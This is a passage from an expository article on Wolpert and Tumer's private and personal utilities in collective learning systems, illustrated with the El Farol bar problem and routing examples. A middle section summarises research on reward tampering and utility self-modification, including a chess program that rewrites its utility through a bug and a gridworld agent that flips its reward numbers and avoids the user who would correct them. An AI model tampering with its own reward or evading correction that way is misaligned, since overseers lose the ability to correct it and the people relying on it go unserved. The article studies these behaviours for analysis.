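# Private and personal utilities: how to say what a learning device is trying to maximise

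## Learning devices, utility functions and collectives

Private utility and personal utility are two ways of saying what a learning device is trying to maximise. A learning device is any component of a system that changes its behaviour by a learning algorithm, such as a network router that learns which way to send packets. A private utility is a function inside the device that its program tries to increase, while a personal utility is a function that an analyst writes down to describe the device from outside. Both terms come from the theory of collectives, the study of large systems in which many separate devices learn at the same time. Wolpert and Tumer set them out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), a survey they wrote at NASA's Ames Research Center.

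### Utilities and rewards

A utility function gives each thing it rates a number, with higher numbers for better things. In the 1999 theory, it rates histories, which are complete records of what a system does from start to finish. Only the order of the numbers matters. If three histories have the values 1, 2 and 3, changing these to 10, 11 and 5,000 keeps the same ranking, and Wolpert and Tumer count the two sets of numbers as the same utility. The same is true of any other increasing transformation. It is therefore meaningless to say that a device's utility doubled, or that one device has more utility than another.

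Wolpert and Tumer call the utility of the whole system a "Von Neumann" utility, which could mislead a reader who knows the term from economics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it, is about preferences between lotteries. A utility function whose expected value puts the lotteries in the right order exists if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms of rationality. For ranking lotteries, the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected value of 1.5, so it ranks above the middle outcome. Taking square roots keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes their values to 0, 1 and about 1.73. The gamble is then worth about 0.87 and ranks below the middle outcome. Wolpert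 and Tumer need only the ordering because they treat their systems as deterministic, so each starting state leads to one history and there are no lotteries to compare.

A reward rates one moment, and a device receives it at that moment. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent's reward function as a surrogate for its utility function. The reward depends only on the present state of the system, so the agent can potentially observe it, whereas the utility expresses the agent's ultimate goal and can depend on everything that happens. The utility of a history is usually the sum of its rewards. This sum is often discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

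Some utilities are not sums of this kind. Suppose someone rates a bar's history by its worst week, and each week is either good or bad. Over two weeks, good-good ranks first and the other three histories tie. Adding up a score for each week cannot give this ranking. Since bad-bad ties with bad-good, the second week would have to earn the same score whether it was good or bad, but then good-good would tie with good-bad.

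In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a sum of rewards to represent a set of preferences over histories. Under weaker conditions, a step can also multiply the rewards that follow it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. It proves, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates, that a reward depending only on the current situation can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories shrinks the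 difference between them by the factor γ. The 1999 theory needs none of these conditions because its utilities can be any function of a history, though its experiments use sums.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to shape behaviour. A learner takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) so that later rewards tend to be higher. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it gets evidence about an action only by taking it. This creates a tension between exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploration (trying others in case they are better). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two simple compromises. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. A learner that uses Boltzmann exploration can pick any action,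 but is more likely to pick those with higher estimated rewards.

### Many learners and one world utility

Wolpert and Tumer argue that a single reinforcement learner cannot run a large system because it would have to search too many combinations of actions. A system with 168 components and seven options for each has about 10^142 combinations. Giving each component its own learner makes each search small, but the designer must then choose a goal for each learner so that the system as a whole does well.

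They named such a system a COIN, for "collective intelligence". Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* later used the plainer word "collective". A collective is a system of many learning devices and a world utility, written G, which rates the behaviour of the whole system. Their examples include communication satellites, packet routing, power grids and scheduling jobs across a network of computers. Most collectives have little central control or communication. A hub may broadcast one message to all the devices, but it does not send each one its own instructions.

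The world utility belongs to the designer or analyst. For a data network it might be total throughput, which comes with the task. If the task doesn't supply a world utility, Tumer and Wolpert allow the analyst to construct one, for instance by summing the agents' own utilities or taking the utility of the worst-off agent. These choices would lead to different behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer also apply the idea to a national economy, with average gross domestic product over time as the world utility, even though the people in the economy mostly pursue personal goals.

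G assigns a single number to a worldline, written ζ, which is the full history of the states of every part of the system over discrete time steps. The state of a device at one step includes its visible actions, the values it has observed, its internal parameters and every variable in its learning algorithm. To compare two possible futures at some moment, one attaches each to the same past and checks which complete worldline has the higher G.

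Wolpert and Tumer show that a single utility function can describe ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the learner tries to maximise a different quantity at each time t′, namely the discounted sum of rewards from t′ onwards. Let G be the discounted sum from time 0, and take two worldlines that are identical until t′. Subtracting one value of G from the other cancels the rewards before t′ and leaves the difference between the two sums from t′ onwards, multiplied by γ^t′. A utility function is only used to rank worldlines, and because γ^t′ is positive, G ranks these two in the same order as the sum from t′ onwards.

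The system's dynamics, written C, deterministically map the state at one moment to all later states. If noise affects the system, the analyst treats it as coming from an extra component called the environment. A device that picks "at random" uses a pseudo-random number generator whose state is part of ζ. A collective therefore has a single worldline that never branches, and saying that a device could have done better at some moment means comparing the actual worldline with another in which the device's state was different.

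C includes the devices' own learning, which Wolpert and Tumer call "microlearning". They use "macrolearning" for adjustments that someone makes from outside while the system runs, such as a designer changing the devices' goals after watching which devices influence one another. C does not cover macrolearning, so anyone trying to work out C by observation has to separate the effects of these interventions from those of the system's own dynamics. The boundary is partly a matter of convention, because if an automatic process makes the changes, the analyst can count that process as part of the system.

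### The bar problem

The running example comes from economics. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) argued that people are usually incapable of the perfect deductive rationality assumed in economic theory, and used a real bar, El Farol in Santa Fe, as an illustration. Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that the bar had Irish music on Thursdays, and people went if they expected it to be quiet and stayed at home if they expected a crowd. Such forecasts defeat themselves, because if most people expect a quiet night, most people go and the bar is full.

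Wolpert and Tumer changed the problem so that agents can no longer stay at home. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend. When all nights count equally, a night with attendance x contributes x·exp(−x/6) to that week's world reward. World utility is the sum of the weekly world rewards.

The contribution of a night is low when the bar is empty and low again when it is packed. One visitor contributes about 0.85. Six visitors contribute about 2.21, which is the maximum, twelve contribute 1.62, and twenty-four only 0.44. Six on each of seven nights would take 42 agents, and there are four times that many. This makes the best arrangement a strange one. If the agents spread out evenly, with 24 on each night, the world reward for the week is about 3.1. If six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 all crowd into the seventh, it is about 13.2, and no other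 arrangement does better. (In a second version only one night counts, with a weight of seven. The best arrangement then has six agents on that night and the other 162 anywhere else.)

The designer chooses the reward each agent gets after a visit, which may or may not be the world reward. Wolpert and Tumer tried three rules. The most obvious one splits each night's contribution to the world reward equally among the agents who came, which gives each of them exp(−x/6).

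The agents all run the same simple learning algorithm. Each one stores seven numbers, Q₁ to Q₇, which are its estimates of the reward for attending on each night. Every week goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a night at random, with a bias towards nights that have high estimates. The probability of night i is exp(Qᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(Q/T) over all seven nights. T is a positive number called the temperature.
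2. The agent attends and receives its reward r.
3. It moves the estimate for that night part of the way towards r. The new estimate is Q + λ(r − Q), where the learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. The other six estimates stay as they were.
4. The temperature falls over time, and the agent goes back to the first step.

Suppose an agent's estimate for Friday is 0.5, λ is 0.1, and twelve agents turn up on Friday. Under the equal-split rule, each receives exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the agent's estimate drops to about 0.46. Over many visits, the estimate becomes a weighted average of the agent's Friday rewards, with the most recent visits weighted most heavily.

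The temperature controls how strongly the estimates affect the agent's choice. Suppose one night has an estimate of 1 and the other six have estimates of 0.5. At T = 10 the agent picks the night with the higher estimate about 15% of the time, barely more than the one in seven expected by chance. It picks that night 22% of the time at T = 1 and 96% at T = 0.1. As the temperature falls, the agent therefore goes from trying every night to nearly always choosing the one with the highest estimate.

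Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call such a device an independent learner, because it ignores the other agents' actions when it updates its estimates. A bar agent treats the other 167 as part of whatever makes Friday's rewards high or low. But the others are learning too, so the rewards it is trying to estimate keep shifting, and Claus and Boutilier point out that the usual guarantee of convergence no longer holds. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found temporary cooperation and oscillations in groups of independent learners.

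Wolpert and Tumer call the algorithm "extremely primitive" and chose it because it is easy to follow. Apart from a few settings such as the temperature, a bar agent carries only its seven estimates from one week to the next. It has no model of the bar, does not plan ahead, and keeps no running total of its rewards. Its goal can still be described in several ways. Since the program considers only the coming visit, one might say that the agent is trying to maximise this week's reward. If the reward is a surrogate for a utility over the whole history, the goal is the total over all weeks. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, borrow a third description from physics and treat the same agent as approximately minimising a free energy. In terms of rewards, its pick probabilities maximise the expected estimate plus T times the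 entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its picks. If the designer gives every agent the full world reward, G itself becomes a candidate. Which of these functions, if any, is the agent trying to maximise?

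## Private and personal utilities defined

Wolpert and Tumer define a device's private utility using the variables that make up its state. If some of these variables, "under one particular interpretation", represent a utility that the program is trying to maximise, that utility is the device's private utility. Their example is a set of bits in a computer's memory that specify a subroutine the device can call to rate a complete worldline. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, likewise expect a private utility to be stored as computer code. The program must also use what is stored, so a utility whose formula sat unused on a router's disk would not be a private utility.

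The bar agents are a less obvious case. Wolpert and colleagues require an agent's initial state to include everything about the agent that affects what happens later, including its private utility "if it has one". By this rule, the reward formula the designer picks for a bar agent is part of the agent's state, although the agent's learning algorithm uses only the rewards the formula produces.

A personal utility, like world utility, takes a worldline and returns a number. The analyst assigns one to each device, whether or not anything in the device represents it. Wolpert and Tumer describe personal utilities as "external mathematical constructions" that are not given by any component of ζ. Wolpert and colleagues call them an "artificial construct" and use them to extend the mathematics beyond devices that run machine-learning algorithms. Two analysts can assign different personal utilities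 to the same router without contradicting each other, because neither makes a claim about what the router contains.

World utility has to stay the same over time, because designers need to rank all possible histories before they start work. But the analyst can let a personal utility change from one moment to the next, even if the later version conflicts with the earlier one. Wolpert and Tumer remark that a device whose goal kept changing inconsistently would become "confused", but that this might make the system as a whole perform better. For simplicity, they mostly use personal utilities that don't change.

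There are two terms because one can't always identify a single function as the one a device is trying to maximise. This is called the teleological problem. A theorem about personal utilities holds whether or not anyone has solved it for the devices in question.

### Four cases with one router

Tumer and Wolpert use a small network that can illustrate how the two kinds of utility are related. Router X sends one packet at a time through either A or B, and router Y sends one through either B or C. The cost to each packet depends on how many packets are passing through the same place. Tumer and Wolpert leave the costs general, but in this example a packet's cost is 4 at A and 2 at C. At B, the cost is 1 for a packet on its own and 3 for each packet if both go there. Y's choice is available to X before X chooses.

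| Y's choice | X's choice | Cost of X's packet | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 4 | 5 |
| B | B | 3 | 6 |
| C | A | 4 | 6 |
| C | B | 1 | 3 |

Two utilities are natural candidates for X. The own-cost utility is minus the cost of X's packets. The total-cost utility, which is also the world utility here, is minus the cost of all packets. If Y's packet goes to C, both utilities are higher when X sends its packet to B. If Y's packet goes to B, the own-cost utility is still higher when X chooses B, but the total-cost utility is higher when X chooses A, because sending X's packet to B raises the cost of Y's packet from 1 to 3.

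Suppose X follows a fixed rule and sends every packet through B. X has no private utility, because its state contains the rule but nothing that represents a utility. An analyst can still assign X the own-cost utility as its personal utility, and will find that X always makes the best choice by that standard.

This version of X doesn't learn, and Wolpert (2003) notes in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that non-learning agents in particular need not have private utilities. A more sophisticated device might not have one either. Wolpert and Tumer imagine an algorithm that tries to steer the whole system towards a worldline where, for some set of personal utilities, the devices do well and any change in one device that raises its personal utility also raises world utility. The designer wouldn't know in advance which utilities these would be. Wolpert and Tumer say such a device needn't have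 a private utility "in the usual sense". One could still call the search itself a goal, as they do in quotation marks.

X now has a learning program and code for the own-cost utility. The program estimates the utility of each choice and picks the choice with the higher estimate, which is roughly how the learning routers in Tumer and Wolpert's experiments work. If the analyst also chooses the own-cost utility as X's personal utility, the private and personal utilities are the same function. But the private utility is in the router's memory and the personal utility is in the analyst's notes, so a fault that corrupted the router's code might change the private utility without changing the personal one.

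Wolpert and colleagues write γ for a private utility and g for a personal utility, and have to set γ equal to g as a separate step. Wolpert and Tumer often assume that the designer will deploy the personal utilities, meaning install them in the devices as private utilities, and they then usually use the two terms interchangeably.

**A private utility that differs from the personal utility.** The analyst may care more about the network than about X's packets, and so assign X the total-cost utility as its personal utility while X's code still contains the own-cost utility. X then makes the best choice by its personal utility when Y uses C, but not when Y uses B. This difference doesn't mean X is faulty or the analyst has made a mistake.

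Whether a system is factored can depend on which of the two utilities is used. A utility is factored if any change in the device's state that raises it also raises world utility, and vice versa. X's private utility is not factored, because when Y uses B, switching from A to B cuts the cost of X's packet from 4 to 3 but raises the total from 5 to 6. The total-cost utility is trivially factored because it is the world utility. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a system can be factored for personal utilities that differ from its private ones.

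A device can even perform better on a personal utility than on its own private utility. Suppose X's out-of-date information puts the cost of sending a packet through B at 5 when Y is there. X then chooses A, at a cost of 4 instead of 3, which is the wrong choice by its private utility but the right one by the total-cost utility. Wolpert and Tumer allow that an incompetent learner can be lucky in this way. The utility that best fits a device's behaviour is therefore not always the one its program is trying to maximise.

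**Conflicting readings.** Suppose X's code adds the cost of X's packet to w times the cost of Y's packet and returns the negative of the sum. The number w is stored in X's memory, and another part of X's program adjusts it as the network runs. The code gives the own-cost utility when w is 0 and the total-cost utility when w is 1.

Wolpert and Tumer discuss stored bits like these and allow two ways to describe X's private utility. Either it changes over time, and w determines what it is at each moment, or X has a single, fixed private utility that depends on w just as it depends on the costs.

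The two readings can give different answers about whether X has done well. Suppose both packets go through B, costing 3 each, and w falls from 1 to 0. The code now returns −3 instead of −6. If the utility is fixed, X has improved its score without rerouting either packet. If the utility changes with w, X has switched to a different goal, and comparing the two scores doesn't show whether it has done better. Even complete knowledge of X's memory would not determine which reading to use.

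### What happens when each utility changes

Changing a device's private utility generally changes what the system does, whereas changing its personal utility changes only the description. In the router example, suppose that Y uses B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, whatever X does. If X's private utility is the own-cost utility and its information is accurate, X always uses B. The total cost is then 6 for 40% of the time and 3 for 60%, an average of 4.2.

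If an analyst assigns X the own-cost utility, X always makes the best choice, and the total cost is 3 in 60% of cases. If the analyst assigns X the total-cost utility instead, X makes the best choice 60% of the time, and the total cost is 3 exactly when it does. Both utilities therefore give a 60% chance of a total cost of 3.

If the designer instead replaces X's private utility with the total-cost utility, X starts using A whenever Y uses B. The total cost in those cases drops from 6 to 5, and the average drops from 4.2 to 3.8.

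Wolpert makes the general point in a footnote to the 2003 theory, in which an equation relates the design of a system to its world utility. A simplified version is:

P(G | s) = Σₙ P(G | n, s) × P(n | s)

Here s is everything the designer sets, including the private utilities, and n is how well the devices do by the utilities the analyst has assigned them. The equation groups the possible outcomes by n and then sums over the groups. Assigning different utilities changes the grouping, so both terms on the right can change, but the total stays the same. Wolpert calls the assigned utility "just an expansion variable" for this reason. Changing a private utility, however, changes s, so it generally changes the probabilities of different values of G.

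The footnote compares different assigned utilities "while leaving *s* unchanged". This condition matters because a designer might study some personal utilities, conclude that X needs different code, and install it. The personal utilities would then have influenced the system, but only by leading the designer to change the private utility.

The 1999 theory treats two utilities as the same if they rank all histories in the same order, but a learning device's behaviour can also depend on the actual numbers its private utility produces. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but can change what a bar agent does. Once the agent's estimates have also grown tenfold, the effect on its choices is the same as cutting the temperature to a tenth, so it more often picks the night with the highest estimated reward.

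### Performance measures in textbooks

Artificial intelligence textbooks make a similar distinction. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "performance measure" for the criteria that determine how successful an agent is. According to *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, the designer typically chooses this measure, which rates the sequence of states the environment goes through. The agent's opinion of its own performance doesn't count, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The textbook also describes utility-based agents, which use an internal utility function to compare the states their actions would lead to.

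One example in the chapter is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other one. Suppose the performance measure gives a point for each clean square at each time step, and clean squares stay clean. The vacuum cleaner is then rational, meaning no other agent can expect a higher score. If the measure also subtracts a point for each move, the same machine does poorly, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. The program is the same in both cases and contains no utility function.

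A performance measure can affect behaviour if someone builds an agent to maximise it. The chapter warns against rewarding a vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it cleans up, because a rational agent could clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again.

A utility-based agent's internal utility function is much like a private utility. Performance measures resemble personal utilities less closely. A performance measure is a standard of success, so in this respect it is closer to world utility. A personal utility need not describe anything that anyone wants. For example, an analyst could assign a router a personal utility that rises with every delay. A personal utility can also depend on the device's internal state, whereas the textbook's performance measure depends only on the environment.

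### How the terms changed

The group did not use these terms consistently. In an earlier paper, from May 1999, Wolpert and colleagues used one term, "local utility", for the goal given to an agent. Agents that strongly affected one another could be grouped into a "subworld", whose members all shared the same local utility.

The distinction between private and personal utilities came later that year and soon became less prominent. In their paper on Braess' paradox, Tumer and Wolpert used the letter g for private utilities and defined "factored" in terms of them. In the original theory, g had stood for personal utilities, and a system could be factored even if it had no private utilities. Tumer and Wolpert mentioned only in passing that the mathematics could be extended beyond machine-learning agents.

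Wolpert brought back a separate outside function in 2003 under the name "coordinate utility", and described the earlier personal utilities as "roughly analogous". A coordinate holds some features of the system fixed, such as the actions of every agent except one, and its utility ranks the possibilities that remain. Coordinate utility is more general because the system doesn't have to be divided into agents or extend over time.

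By 2003, "private utility" had acquired a looser meaning. Wolpert's theory from that year is about systems whose components "can be viewed as though they were agents" trying to increase their private utilities. It formally connects an agent's private utility only to its behaviour, and makes no assumptions about what goes on "under the hood". The paper also discusses learning algorithms that are "overtly trying" to maximise private utilities, which is closer to the 1999 definition.

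In their survey of collectives, Tumer and Wolpert give every agent a private utility, again written g. They apply the term to satellites and routers, whose goals a designer can choose, and also to people, who already have goals. In *Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) summarises another chapter and equates the private utilities in an economy with the "personal rewards" that people are trying to maximise. "Personal" here refers to a person's own goal, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in "personal utility".

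Whether a device has a private utility can depend on which of the two meanings is used. A router that always uses B can be viewed as minimising the cost of its own packets, so in the looser sense it has a private utility. By the 1999 definition it has none, because nothing in its state represents that goal.

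## Why a device's own utility cannot always be identified

The teleological problem, as Wolpert and Tumer state it, is that one can't always identify the utility a device is trying to increase. The device might contain no such function, or its state might be consistent with several.

Their paper doesn't list the causes, but it and the companion paper on the bar problem contain examples. Some of the difficulties come from not knowing enough about the device. Suppose a router stores one number for each outgoing link, and the numbers could be either utilities or delays. Anyone who can read the program can tell which they are, because it picks the link with the largest number if they are utilities and the smallest if they are delays. Other difficulties would remain even if the analyst could read all of the device's code and memory.

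### Devices with no utility inside

The steering algorithm from the previous section does not need a private utility. It succeeds if the system is factored for some set of personal utilities and the devices perform well on those utilities. Wolpert and Tumer admit that not knowing these utilities in advance is "odd".

In the example of router X, the own-cost utility meets both conditions if router Y uses C, because B is then best both for X's packet and for the total. If Y uses B, a successful steering algorithm would send X's packet through A, and the own-cost utility would not meet both conditions. Whether it describes X therefore depends on what Y will do, which the designer may not know.

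The total-cost utility qualifies in both cases because it is the world utility, which makes the example weaker than it looks. Wolpert and Tumer prove that if a system is factored for some utility, a device scores exactly as well by that utility as by world utility. So whenever the steering algorithm succeeds with any utility, world utility meets the same two conditions, and the designer could have named it in advance. This makes world utility a safe choice of personal utility, but the algorithm might not contain any code that rates worldlines by total cost. It might steer by some indirect sign of success, such as which devices seem to affect one another.

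Reading X's program would show that X has no private utility. An analyst could still make up a utility that X's behaviour maximises. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, any policy is optimal under a utility that gives the highest value to following it.

### One stored bit, two readings

In other cases the device clearly contains a utility routine, but it is hard to say which function the routine represents. Suppose a router can deliver up to 60 packets an hour, and its utility routine begins by checking a stored bit. If the bit is 0, the routine returns the number of packets delivered. If the bit is 1, it returns 100 regardless of how many packets the router delivers.

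Both readings from the previous section apply. The router can be described as having a packet-counting utility now and a different one if the bit changed, or as having a fixed utility that depends on the number of packets and the bit.

As long as the router can't change the bit, the readings lead to the same predictions. While the bit is 0, the router delivers as many packets as it can. If an engineer sets it to 1, every choice scores 100, so none is better for the router than another.

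Now suppose the router discovers that sending a certain packet to itself sets the bit to 1. By the fixed utility, this is the best thing it can do, because it raises the score from 60 to 100. By the packet-counting utility it gains nothing, and may lose a lot if the router later stops bothering to deliver packets. (If the router could deliver 150 packets an hour, the fixed utility would also favour leaving the bit alone, and the readings would agree again.)

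Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied agents with a very similar choice. At each step, their agents take an ordinary action and also choose the utility function they will have at the next step. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future, and in whether they foresee that a new utility function will change their later actions. Applied to the router, the three types behave as follows:

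| Type of agent | Utility used to score the future | Foresees its changed behaviour? | What the router does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each future step | Either | Sets the bit to 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | Is indifferent to the bit |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | Has no reason to set the bit, and usually a reason not to |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. They prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to type the command. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, its total discounted utility is 10, the maximum. A realistic agent would not type the command, because its later self would no longer try to win and would play worse chess.

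*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it evaluates changes by its current one and modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 paper drops the strict-gain condition and shows that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every action it later takes is still optimal by its original utility function.

The hedonistic agent acts like a router with a fixed utility that takes the bit as an argument, while the other two act like routers whose utility changes with the bit. This comparison is an interpretation that Everitt and colleagues don't make themselves. Their utility functions can't take the self-modification as an argument, so the fixed-utility reading enters their framework only as a way of scoring the future. Their results also show that the changing-utility reading is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether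 the router foresees the effects of the change.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later applied similar ideas to reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its rewards. In one example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two stored numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond, and the agent can flip each number by standing on a particular tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers.

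An agent that maximises the rewards it will actually receive sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Another agent might instead score the future by the present numbers. If it foresees how a change would affect its later actions, it avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. If it ignores such effects, it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects it, and it then gathers diamonds.

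Everitt and colleagues write the first agent's utility as the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the grid and Θₜ stands for the stored numbers at step t. The other two agents maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the present step. Both sums use the same reward formula R and the same stored numbers, but they are different utility functions.

They also observe that a standard Markov decision process isn't enough to tell whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because this model specifies only the states, the actions, their effects and the rewards. Someone has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function. Without that interpretation, flipping a number is just another way to earn reward, like pushing a diamond into the goal area.

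Knowing more about the device can help here if it plans ahead. A complete record of the router's memory would show only that the bit is 0, but the planning code would show whether the router scores a future in which the bit is 1 by counting packets or by returning 100. For devices that learn without planning, the answer may depend on the learning rule. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore how a changed reward function affects later actions, whereas some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take those effects into account. But if nothing the device does can affect the bit, as with the number w in the previous section, the code may contain nothing that favours either reading.

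### Where the device ends

A private utility is part of a device's state, so the analyst has to decide where the device ends. Wolpert and Tumer note that a computational device may be a processor alone, a processor with its main memory, or both with an external storage device. If a router's utility routine is on an external disk, the router has a private utility only under the last definition, even though the hardware and its behaviour are the same under all three.

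A bar agent raises the same issue. Suppose the bar's owner calculates every agent's reward and sends each agent a single number. The reward formula is then outside the agent if the agent is only its seven estimates and a learning rule, but inside if the agent includes the owner's computer. Both choices have precedents. According to Everitt and colleagues, the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, yet people often count the process that produces rewards as part of the agent. In Wolpert's 2003 theory, an agent's "worldview" is all the information it uses to choose its move, which may or may not include the form of its own private utility.

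A border can also enclose more than one learner. Wolpert lets the analyst divide a system into agents in any way, and even change the number of agents as the system runs. Suppose routers X and Y each minimise the cost of their own packet. X then always uses B, so Y uses C, where its packet costs 2 instead of 3. The total cost is 3, the lowest possible. An analyst could describe this as two devices that each minimise the cost of their own packet, or as one device that minimises the total.

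The descriptions predict different behaviour if the cost at C rises from 2 to 3.5. Two separate routers would both use B, for a total of 6, while a single device minimising the total would keep Y's packet at C, for a total of 4.5. Reading the programs would also help, since it would show whether any code computes the total. It would show what is inside each border the analyst might draw, but not where the border ought to be.

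### Which moment the utility is for

The analyst also has to decide what period a utility covers. With the usual discounting, one utility for the whole history agrees with the device's ranking at every moment. Other ways of weighting the future don't have this property.

Suppose a router can send 10 packets tomorrow or wait and send 12 the day after. Each day, its program counts packets sent that day in full and packets sent later at half. Today, the options are worth 5 and 6, so the router plans to wait. Tomorrow, they will be worth 10 and 6, so it will send the 10 packets. The two days' calculations rank the same pair of histories in opposite orders, so no single utility for whole histories matches both.

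Wolpert and Tumer call this kind of device "confused". In a footnote, they add that it can be hard even to define the best action for such a device. Whether an action is best now depends on what the device will do later. If those later actions must also be best, by the utilities the device will have then, they depend on still later actions, and so on without end.

Everitt and colleagues treat a device whose objective can change as a series of agents, one for each step, each with its own objective. Such a device might push rocks into the goal area until its reward function changes, and then push them out to make room for diamonds. An analyst can describe it as a single device whose utility changes or as a series of devices, each with its own utility.

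An analyst who knew the packet-sending router's entire program could predict every choice it makes, but could not identify a single lasting utility, because the router doesn't have one.

The period covered by the bar agents' goal is less clear. Their programs take only the coming visit into account, which suggests a short-term goal. But in the early weeks the agents often pick nights with low reward estimates. This experimentation lowers the reward they can expect that week and helps them only if better estimates lead to better picks later, which fits a long-term goal.

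### Reward or free energy

Wolpert and colleagues describe machine-learning agents as "striving to increase" a private utility, but they also treat the bar agents as minimising a free energy. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the expected estimate plus T times the entropy of the picks.

A case with two nights shows how much the descriptions differ. Suppose the agent's estimates are 1 and 0, both are accurate, and the temperature is 1. The rule from the bar problem picks the better night with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. If p is the probability of picking the better night, the expected reward is p and the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Their sum increases with p until p/(1 − p) equals e, which is again at 73%, and then falls:

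| Chance of picking the better night | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The agent makes the wrong choice 27% of the time if its goal is reward alone, but its choice probabilities are exactly right if its goal is reward plus entropy.

Researchers now use the second goal on purpose, in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, some policy without randomness is always optimal if the agent can observe the full state, as *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) notes. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is random, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is unique for the situations the agent can reach.

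The descriptions also differ in what changes as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent picks the better night more than 99.99% of the time. If its goal is reward, it is exploring less in pursuit of the same goal. If its goal is reward plus T times entropy, the goal has changed, because entropy gets less weight as T falls.

A third description has no entropy in the goal. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that maximising reward plus entropy is also optimal when the reward function is uncertain or variable. The 2021 paper proves a related result for an opponent who picks the rewards to hurt the agent. In the two-night case, suppose an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities can replace the rewards 1 and 0 with a and b, as long as e^(1−a) + e^(−b) is at most 2, so the opponent can lower one reward only by raising the other. If the agent always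 picks the first night, the opponent can cut its reward to about 0.31. If it picks that night 73% of the time, its expected reward is at least 0.62, and no other probability guarantees as much. The same 73% is therefore optimal for an agent that cares only about reward but expects such an opponent.

Wolpert and colleagues explain that they used random picks to trade off exploration and exploitation, so they saw the randomness as a means of getting reward. Their program also stores estimates of reward and never calculates an entropy. By the 1999 definition, this makes reward the better candidate for the private utility. But a programmer who wanted to maximise reward plus entropy could have written exactly the same rule, because its exponentials are the solution to that problem. We therefore can't tell from the code alone which problem the rule is meant to solve.

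A two-stage choice would rule out one version of the entropy goal. Suppose an agent first chooses between a bar with a single night worth 1 and a bar with two nights worth 0.8 each. At a temperature of 1, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy over both stages chooses the second bar 62% of the time, because the later choice between nights adds entropy. An agent that learns only from rewards and picks by the same exponential rule chooses it 45% of the time. The bar agents would behave like this second agent, because their estimates are averages of rewards alone. Their goal could still be to maximise the expected reward plus the entropy of each pick taken separately, which fits every pick they make.

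## Reasons to describe a device from outside, and objections

Wolpert and Tumer respond to the teleological problem by stating their theorems in terms of personal utilities alone wherever they can. They call this approach behaviourist, psychologists' term for studying what people and animals do without making claims about their minds. They also have practical reasons for it, which would apply even if every device stored one clearly labelled utility.

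### Detailed models and their limits

The obvious way to design a collective is to start by building a detailed model of the system, with adjustable settings such as the devices' utilities, their learning algorithms and who communicates with whom. The designer then works out what behaviour each combination of settings leads to and searches for one with high expected world utility.

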